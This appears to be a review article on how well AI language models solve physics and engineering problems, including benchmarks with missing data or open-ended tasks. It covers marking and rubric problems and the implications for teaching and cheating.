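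Suppose a shell is 20 metres up and moving horizontally at 10 metres per second when it splits into equal halves. One half is thrown upwards at 10 metres per second and the other downwards at the same speed. The upper half lands 32.8 metres further on and the lower half 12.4 metres, an average of 22.6 metres. The unbroken shell would have landed at 20.2 metres. In all four attempts, the model ignored the fact that the halves land at different times.

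These mistakes resemble the modelling errors of 2023 more than that year's calculation errors. The model could handle the physics and mathematics, but lost track of the question's requirements or constraints.

The corrected scores also depend only on final answers. Yeadon and colleagues checked the working in 154 solutions that reached the right answer and found a false step in 24 (16%).

### Why PhysElite's best score is only 33.7%

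The audit did not include PhysElite, the collection of Chinese Olympiad training problems that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. The best-performing model on PhysElite, Grok 4.2, solved 33.7% of the problems, which seems hard to reconcile with the corrected scores above.

The models tested are part of the reason. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all older than the models in the audit. They ran Claude without extended thinking, and no model could use tools in the main test. On a subset of 400 problems, access to Python raised Claude's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 3.5.

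A gain of that size fits Claude's pattern of errors. It failed 72% of the problems, and about a quarter of the failures that Xu and colleagues classified were slips in algebra or arithmetic. Fixing all of these slips would add about 17 points. The match is only rough because the subset contained extra numerical problems. This test also directly compared one model with and without code, which the textbook and German Olympiad studies did not do.

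Diagrams caused some failures too. One problem asks for the thickness d of a transparent film from a graph of how much light passes through it at each frequency. Claude derived the right formula:

d = c/(2nΔν)

where c is the speed of light, n is the film's refractive index (1.3) and Δν is the spacing between peaks. It misread the spacing as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35, so it got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50.

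A problem counts as solved only if every part is right. Claude scored 28.1% by this strict standard and 49.6% when AI judges marked its working step by step.

Some of the problems are also unsuitable for a chatbot. One sample in the paper is a laboratory exercise that requires shining a lamp onto a piece of a CD-ROM, measuring how a light sensor responds to each colour and plotting the results. Another is to find how long the water in a lake takes to slosh back and forth. The reference answer is the theoretical formula multiplied by 1.15, a correction from tables of measurements. For Lake Vättern in Sweden, the theory gives 2.8 hours and the corrected formula gives 3.2. A model that left out the correction would give an answer outside the 5% tolerance.

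Xu and colleagues reviewed 800 problems and found no errors in the solution steps. They checked transcription, translation, labels and reasoning, but not whether a chatbot had everything it needed to answer.

The students' 48.5% is also generous, because Xu and colleagues kept the best score among the two or three students who attempted each problem, while the models' scores are averages. The gap between students and models is probably smaller than it looks.

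### Fifty unpublished calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided many of these difficulties by collecting new problems. Specialists contributed 50 calculations from current theoretical physics whose answers had not appeared in public. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many require adapting a published calculation to new conditions. For example, one problem is to redo in four dimensions a black hole calculation from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime.

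The researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas so that a program could not reject a correct answer for being written differently, as had happened with the rope question. Two questions turned out to leave a convention open, and answers using any of the conventions the models had chosen were accepted. The Yale team would have repaired or dropped those questions.

All five systems could write and run code. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each one solved.

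| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score cost less than $3 per problem. Each system attempted the set only once under each condition. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%, by the Wilson formula given earlier.

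With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no system solved. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The question writer had a large advantage because the curve was drawn from the equation, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the wording. Without web search, Astra also wrongly rejected two other problems as impossible.

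The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. The Yale auditors found the same kind of mistake in published benchmarks, but these specialists corrected their solutions before publication.

Some of the weaker models' mistakes resemble those that GPT-5.6-Sol made in the audit. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, Claude similarly took the starting conditions from a related paper instead of from the question.

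Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report lower scores on a similar task in *PHYRD*. Five models fully solved 49% to 68% of problems that required deriving published results, and 19% to 74% of those with altered conditions. PHYRD uses a rubric for each part of a problem, and Zhang and colleagues found missing arguments and conceptual errors even when the models had tools. Stricter marking may explain some of the difference from TheoPhysEval, which checks only the final numbers.

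### Open research problems

None of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval was an important open question. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a good question and worked out what to calculate. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. The team did not measure how well current agents change direction like this, but in their experience the agents are bad at it.

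Ansari and colleagues gave several unsolved problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

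## Problems with missing data or no single answer, 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, the best models could solve most physics problems that supply all the necessary data. There is much less evidence about problems that leave data out or have no single answer. Most of it comes from detailed studies of single problems and one large engineering benchmark. These tested models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a later model's results on the forty problems from 2023.

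### Will the riders slide down the wall?

In *Student and AI responses to physics problems examined through the lenses*, Sirnoorkar, Zollman and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with students on a problem about a fairground ride called the Gravitron. Riders lean against the inside wall of a cylinder, and the floor drops away once the cylinder is spinning fast enough. The radius is 4.6 metres, the coefficient of friction is 0.2 and the lowest speed is 3 radians per second, or about 29 turns a minute. The question is whether anyone with a mass between 25 and 160 kg will slide down.

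The wall has to push each rider inwards with a force of mω²r to keep them moving in a circle. Friction can hold up at most μ times that force, so a rider stays in place if

μmω²r ≥ mg, or μω²r ≥ g

With these numbers, the left side is 0.2 × 3² × 4.6 = 8.3 m/s². That is less than 9.8, so everyone slides. The range of masses makes no difference because mass cancels out. The ride would have to spin about 9% faster to hold anyone up.

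This problem gives every number and has a definite answer, so it is well-specified in the 2023 study's terms, although Tschisgale and colleagues call it ill-defined. It tests whether the solver can picture the forces and explain the result, but it is a poor test of how a model handles missing data.

The 2024 preprint compares GPT-3.5 with 16 students who had solved the problem aloud in interviews. One of the two versions of the problem also asked for the solver's assumptions and a diagram of the forces. GPT-3.5 wrote well-organised solutions with most of the features of a good explanation, such as identifying the objects involved and how they interact, but every solution contained incorrect reasoning. The students drew diagrams and revised their arguments as they went. Sirnoorkar and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's answers reflect "how physics is talked about", while the students' reflect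 how people practise it.

Part of that contrast comes from the method. The interviewers recorded the students' false starts and corrections, but GPT-3.5 produced only a finished answer. A student's final written solution would not show many revisions either.

The published version of the study added GPT-4o. Tschisgale and colleagues found that GPT-4o was notably more accurate than GPT-3.5 and that both models stated a variety of detailed assumptions, which students often struggle to do. GPT-4 generally left out its assumptions in the ramp problems described earlier. The difference may be partly because one version of the Gravitron problem included an instruction to state them. A model can also list its assumptions and still get the solution wrong, as GPT-3.5 did.

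### Leaving out where the ball starts

Borse, Bralin and colleagues came closer to testing a chatbot on missing information in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026). They gave OpenAI's o4-mini each of three versions of one problem five times. In the problem, a small ball is stuck inside a bowl that spins on a frictionless surface. Someone gently releases the ball, which rolls along the inside without slipping. The task is to plot the ball's height until it passes the bottom of the bowl.

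The version called well-specified states that the ball starts at the rim. The under-specified version omits only the words "at its rim". In the third version, a diagram replaces most of the description.

Those three words can matter a lot. The wall of the bowl is vertical at the rim, so a ball released there always starts by moving down. Further down the wall slopes, and a fast spin can push the ball up it. If the bowl spins about its vertical axis, the ball first moves up when

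ω²R cos θ > g

where ω is the rate of spin, R is the radius of the bowl and θ is the ball's angle from the bottom, measured at the bowl's centre. In a bowl with a radius of 20 cm, a ball released at 45 degrees would start by climbing if the bowl made more than about 1.3 turns a second.

None of the versions gives the masses, the size of the bowl or the rate of spin. They are all under-specified by the 2023 definition and differ only in how much information they leave out.

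Two raters marked the solutions with a rubric designed for students' work, which gives up to five points in each of five categories.

| Version | Total out of 25 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point given | 24 | Correct curve for the height |
| Starting point left out | 20 | Wrong curve, after numerical errors |
| Diagram | 21 | Description of the curve, without numbers |

Without the three words, o4-mini neglected parts of the bowl's rotational energy and the conservation of angular momentum, and then made numerical errors. Borse and colleagues conclude that leaving out information made missing assumptions and oversimplified physics more likely. But the errors they describe are not about where the ball starts, and both versions of the problem give the same information about the bowl's rotational energy and angular momentum.

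The results were fairly consistent over the five attempts, so the difference is probably not just luck. The change in wording, rather than the missing information, could still have caused it. Deleting some words that don't affect the physics would have been a useful control. The test used only one problem and one small model from April 2025, so it is hard to conclude more.

The low mark for the diagram version is also questionable. o4-mini set up much of the analysis but skipped the numerical integration (adding up the motion over many small steps) and described the curve in words. The instruction was only to "plot the height evolution", with no numbers given, so a rough sketch would be a defensible answer. A user who wanted exact values could have asked for them in a second message.

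### Open-ended engineering tasks

EngiBench is the largest test of tasks with no single answer. It has about 1,760 problems, including 43 open-ended tasks at its highest level. The lower levels are well-specified calculations, mostly from existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took the open-ended tasks from mathematical modelling competitions held between 2010 and 2024. They started with nearly 1,000 questions and kept only those that had an official marking scheme and did not depend on complex diagrams or large tables.

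They tested 16 models. On average, the models solved 82.9% of the single-step problems and 66.6% of the multi-step ones. They averaged 5.4 out of 10 on the open-ended tasks. These are some of the individual scores, along with those of the human solutions:

| Solver | Open-ended score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.7 |
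| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that even the best models remain far below human experts. But the human solutions set a very high standard because they were award-winning competition entries. Teams in these competitions usually have three members and several days, while each model just wrote an answer. The judges had also picked the winning entries using the official criteria on which the benchmark's rubrics are based. The study has no scores for ordinary entries, so GPT-4.1 may well have done better than a typical team.

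The researchers also reworded the tasks and had top students solve the new versions. The students also scored 8.7 on these, and the models' average fell only from 5.37 to 5.34. The models therefore probably did not rely much on memorized wording from the competition questions.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and Zhou and colleagues tested none of OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores on well-specified problems have risen a great deal since then. Scores on open-ended tasks have probably risen too, but there seem to be no published EngiBench results for current models.

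### Planning for things to go wrong

The models were relatively good at picking out the relevant information and fairly good at weighing competing aims. They were weaker at applying engineering knowledge and allowing for uncertainty. For example, an answer about weather stations that handled uncertainty poorly scored 1.25 out of 10.

In that problem, several units have to share their weather reports by radio within eight minutes. Each unit has a main station, whose messages always arrive, and two secondary stations, whose messages arrive 80% of the time. The plan must have at least a 97% chance of working. The answer multiplied four messages by 0.8 and reported that 3.2 would arrive on average, which doesn't show whether the plan meets the 97% requirement.

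The obvious remedy is to send messages more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies arrives is

1 − 0.2ⁿ

Two copies give 96%, just short of the 97% target, and three give 99.2%. This assumes the target applies to each message separately. If it applies to all of them together, the stations need more copies. Either way, repeats take time, so fewer units can share the eight minutes. The answer allowed four units but left no time for repeats.

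A much better answer, on a problem about a sheep farm, scored 9.5. The farm has a fixed number of pens, but nobody knows exactly how many ewes will conceive or how many lambs they will have. An empty pen costs 1 unit a day and a missing pen costs 3. The answer treated the uncertain quantities as random and looked for the plan with the lowest expected cost:

expected total of (empty pens + 3 × missing pens)

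With these costs, the farmer does better by keeping some pens spare. Each extra pen costs 1 unit on every day it stays empty and saves 3 units on every day the farm would otherwise have run short. The cost and the saving balance when the farm runs short on about one day in four. A farmer who planned for the average number of sheep would run short on roughly half of all days.

The high score may still be too generous. The marker gave credit for simulating 1,000 scenarios, but several of the passages quoted as evidence are only instructions, such as one to tabulate the average loss. A farmer would also need the results. The paper doesn't mention giving the models a way to run code. If they couldn't run code, the simulation never took place and any results that depend on it were made up.

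### Can the open-ended scores be trusted?

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the open-ended answers, including their own, and people with engineering backgrounds then reviewed the marks. A separate set of human marks suggests that this didn't favour the two models. GPT-4.1 averaged 7.05 when the models marked its answers and 7.21 when people did. Gemini averaged 6.00 from the models and 6.06 from people.

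The rubrics are a bigger concern because some of them reward a particular method. In the weather station problem, half of the marks for engineering knowledge are for mixed-integer programming, a technique for finding the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. This method is sensible, but there are so few possible numbers of units that a solver could try them one by one, and might then reach the best answer but still lose marks.

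The scores are better for comparing models than for judging whether a design would work, because nobody built or simulated the proposed systems. A well-written plan can get a good mark despite a flaw that would show up immediately in use.

### From a situation to an equation

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the problems at the two lower levels to find out where the models went wrong. One version changed the wording or the numbers. Another added relevant formulas, constants and assumptions. A third removed the engineering context and left only the mathematics.

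| Version | Single-step problems | Multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Changed wording or numbers | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Formulas and constants added | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The five-point drop on the changed multi-step problems could mean that the models had memorised some of the originals, which is how the researchers interpret it. But some of the new versions may also be harder, because their instructions for rewriting the problems included making the answer "as difficult as possible".

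The researchers conclude from the rise on the mathematics-only version that the main difficulty is turning a description into mathematics, not the computation. This fits the 2023 study, in which modelling errors were the most common reason for failure.

However, that version does more than remove distracting details. One example in the instructions is about a platform 2 metres wide that sinks 1 cm deeper into water under a load of 60 kg. The task is to find its length. By Archimedes' principle, the extra water that the platform pushes aside must also have a mass of 60 kg, so the length is

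60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000) = 3 metres

The mathematics-only version asks only for the value of that fraction. A model doesn't need to know Archimedes' principle, notice that it applies or decide which numbers go into it. The higher score shows that models lost marks before the calculation, but not at which step.

On multi-step problems, adding formulas raised the average score by 7 points compared with the changed version, and removing the engineering context raised it by another 10.6. Most of the improvement therefore came when the models no longer had to apply the formulas to a situation.

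The averages don't show how much weak and strong models differed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 37.3% of the changed multi-step problems, 53.9% when formulas were added and 69.4% when the problems were given as pure mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2 points when the wording or numbers changed and gained about 2.5 points from each kind of help. By 2025, setting up an ordinary engineering calculation was no longer a major obstacle for a strong model.

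For the open-ended tasks, the researchers made only the reworded version. They considered the other two versions impractical for such complex problems with no single answer. The results therefore don't show what limits models' performance on those tasks.

### Estimating from a photograph

Estimation is a large part of solving under-specified problems, but studies that start with an estimation question sometimes remove it. For example, the final part of the iceberg problem from the German Physics Olympiad is about a photograph of a 114-metre-long ship in front of an iceberg. The solver has to estimate the iceberg's size by comparing it with the ship, then calculate how much energy the iceberg would release if it tipped over.

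In the official solution, the iceberg is about 51 metres wide and 344 metres high, most of it under water. It releases about 1.2 × 10¹¹ joules when it tips over, about the same as 29 tonnes of TNT. The marking scheme also accepts answers based on other plausible measurements.

That flexibility is necessary because small differences in the estimate have a large effect on the answer. For an iceberg as long as it is wide, the energy is proportional to

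W² × H × (H − W)

where W is the width and H the height. A student who judged the height to be 20% greater would get about 43 tonnes of TNT instead of 29. A program that allowed an error of only 5% would reject a perfectly reasonable estimate.

Tschisgale and colleagues changed this part to give the width in the text, because they wanted problems that depended as little as possible on pictures. They also gave the models no marks for taking information from the image. These choices were sensible for their study but removed most of the estimation.

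Unreasonable assumptions can also cause failures on problems that supply all their data. Tschisgale and colleagues cite a benchmark by Feng and colleagues with 1,297 problems from PhD qualifying exams in physics. The best model, o3-mini, solved 59.9%, and incorrect assumptions were among the main causes of error. Bralin and Rebello report that models often fail to use everyday knowledge unless the problem states it. So this weakness persisted after GPT-4, at least until 2025.

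The clearest sign of improvement is still the basketball problem described earlier, in which extra reasoning led GPT-5 to treat the ball as hollow. This improvement involved a single assumption about a familiar object and may not carry over to harder judgements, such as how much load to expect on a bridge.

### Should a model ask, assume or refuse?

When a problem is missing information, a chatbot can ask for it, assume a value, or reply that the problem has no definite answer. Which response is right depends on what the user wants.

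Suppose the Gravitron problem did not give the coefficient of friction. A student practising estimation would want the model to choose a plausible value, say so and carry on. An engineer checking a real ride would need the model to ask for the value, because someone can measure the friction and a wrong guess could injure people. If the model assumed 0.4, it would conclude that the ride was safe, but if the true value were 0.2, everyone would slide.

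There is also an answer that suits both users. The riders stay in place if

μ ≥ g/(ω²r) = 9.8/(3² × 4.6) ≈ 0.24

A model that gave this condition would solve as much of the problem as the data allow. The student could compare 0.24 with a typical value, and the engineer would know what to measure and how much margin the ride has.

GPT-5.6-Sol pointed out that a number was missing from the faulty question about an electron and a detector. That would be useful to someone checking exam questions for mistakes, but the same reply would be unhelpful on the coffee cup problem, where the missing friction is part of the exercise.

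In the 2023 study, ChatGPT rarely asked for missing data and usually supplied it itself. The researchers wanted it to make reasonable assumptions, but doing so would be risky for a user who had the right number and forgot to include it.

The later studies in this section don't measure whether models have become better at asking for missing information. Zhou and colleagues marked each answer against a rubric for a finished design, so a model that replied with a sensible question would have scored badly. Borse and colleagues submitted each problem as a single request, and they don't report any reply in which o4-mini asked where the ball started. A fair test would tell the model what the answer was for and have someone answer its questions.

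### How researchers still cite the 2023 study

Researchers still cite the 2023 study for what AI can't do because there is so little newer evidence. In a paper dated July 2026, Bralin and Rebello write in the present tense that AI struggles with under-specified problems and often fails to make reasonable assumptions. They cite the 2023 study, which tested GPT-4 as it was three years earlier. Their own experiment used ordinary textbook problems, so it couldn't show whether the finding still holds.

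The same paper cites a 2025 study by Horchani as an example of how researchers have moved on to more varied questions. The study compared ChatGPT's performance on traditional problems and "context-rich" ones. Borse and colleagues also cite it, as evidence that newer models show promise on problems that take several steps.

Other papers misdescribe the 2023 result. All forty problems in that study had real-world settings, but Sirnoorkar and colleagues write that the well-specified problems had abstract settings and the under-specified ones had real-world settings. A reader of their summary could easily conclude that ChatGPT failed because the problems were realistic, which the study did not test.

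Tschisgale and colleagues call the under-specified problems ill-defined and conclude that such problems remain especially difficult, although newer models seem to be improving. The improvement they mention is GPT-4o's on the Gravitron problem, which is weak evidence of progress on ill-defined problems because it gives all the necessary data.

Rerunning the forty problems would give a much better basis for any of these statements. GPT-4 solved 2 of 24, which is compatible with a true success rate of 2% to 26%. If a current model solved 18 of the 24, the range would be 55% to 88%, so one attempt at each problem would be enough to show whether there had been a large improvement.

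### Do authentic problems still prevent cheating?

Wang and colleagues advised teachers in 2023 to set authentic problems with missing data, because ChatGPT could not solve them alone. Nobody has shown that current models can solve those particular problems, but teachers should no longer rely on the advice to prevent cheating.

EngiBench gives the strongest reason to doubt that open-ended tasks prevent cheating. A task prevents cheating only if a chatbot's answer would fail. GPT-4.1 scored below award-winning teams, but it still averaged 7 out of 10 on tasks designed to challenge teams of good students for days. A similar mark would be a pass in most courses, and students now have access to much stronger models.

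Some authentic problems may still be too hard for chatbots. The weather station answer would have failed, and o4-mini got the bowl problem wrong when the researchers left out the starting point. But to find such problems, a teacher would have to test each one several times on the latest models and repeat the tests whenever a new model came out, and few teachers have time for that. Students can also supply a missing value themselves or ask the model to reconsider a doubtful assumption, so a chatbot's score alone is a poor guide to what a student with a chatbot could hand in.

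More recent advice is to change how students do the work instead of what the question contains. Europhysics News (2026) notes that models can produce answers to problem sheets and coding exercises in seconds. It suggests less vulnerable alternatives, such as oral exams and laboratory work in which students interpret real data. Tschisgale and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell whether students did unsupervised work themselves. Oral exams don't depend on the current weaknesses of models, but they take far more staff time than marking homework.

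Authentic problems are still useful for teaching. *Exploring the Potential of GenAI in Introductory Physics Courses* (2025) is by a teacher who has worked with open-ended, real-world problems for more than 17 years. The teacher sees AI as an opportunity to teach expert problem-solving in more complex situations, but only after students learn the basic physics, so the proposed course covers concepts first and complex problems later. This is close to the division of labour Wang and colleagues suggested, in which people do the modelling and AI does the well-specified parts, though AI can now do much of the modelling too.

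Students who work with AI in this way need to be able to judge its answers, and solving problems alone may not teach them how. Borse and colleagues had 24 groups of students assess o4-mini's solution to the diagram version of the bowl problem. Beforehand, 15 groups had solved a simpler problem about a rolling ball, while the other nine had critiqued an AI solution to it using guiding questions.

Many groups that had only solved the simpler problem gave the solution high marks because it looked polished. Others objected to it because they misunderstood the physics. Several groups that had practised critiquing noticed, as the expert raters had, that the numerical integration was missing. These groups may have had an advantage because the guiding questions covered the same five categories as the final assessment. The researchers also assigned whole lab sections to each kind of preparation, so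 differences between sections could explain some of the result.
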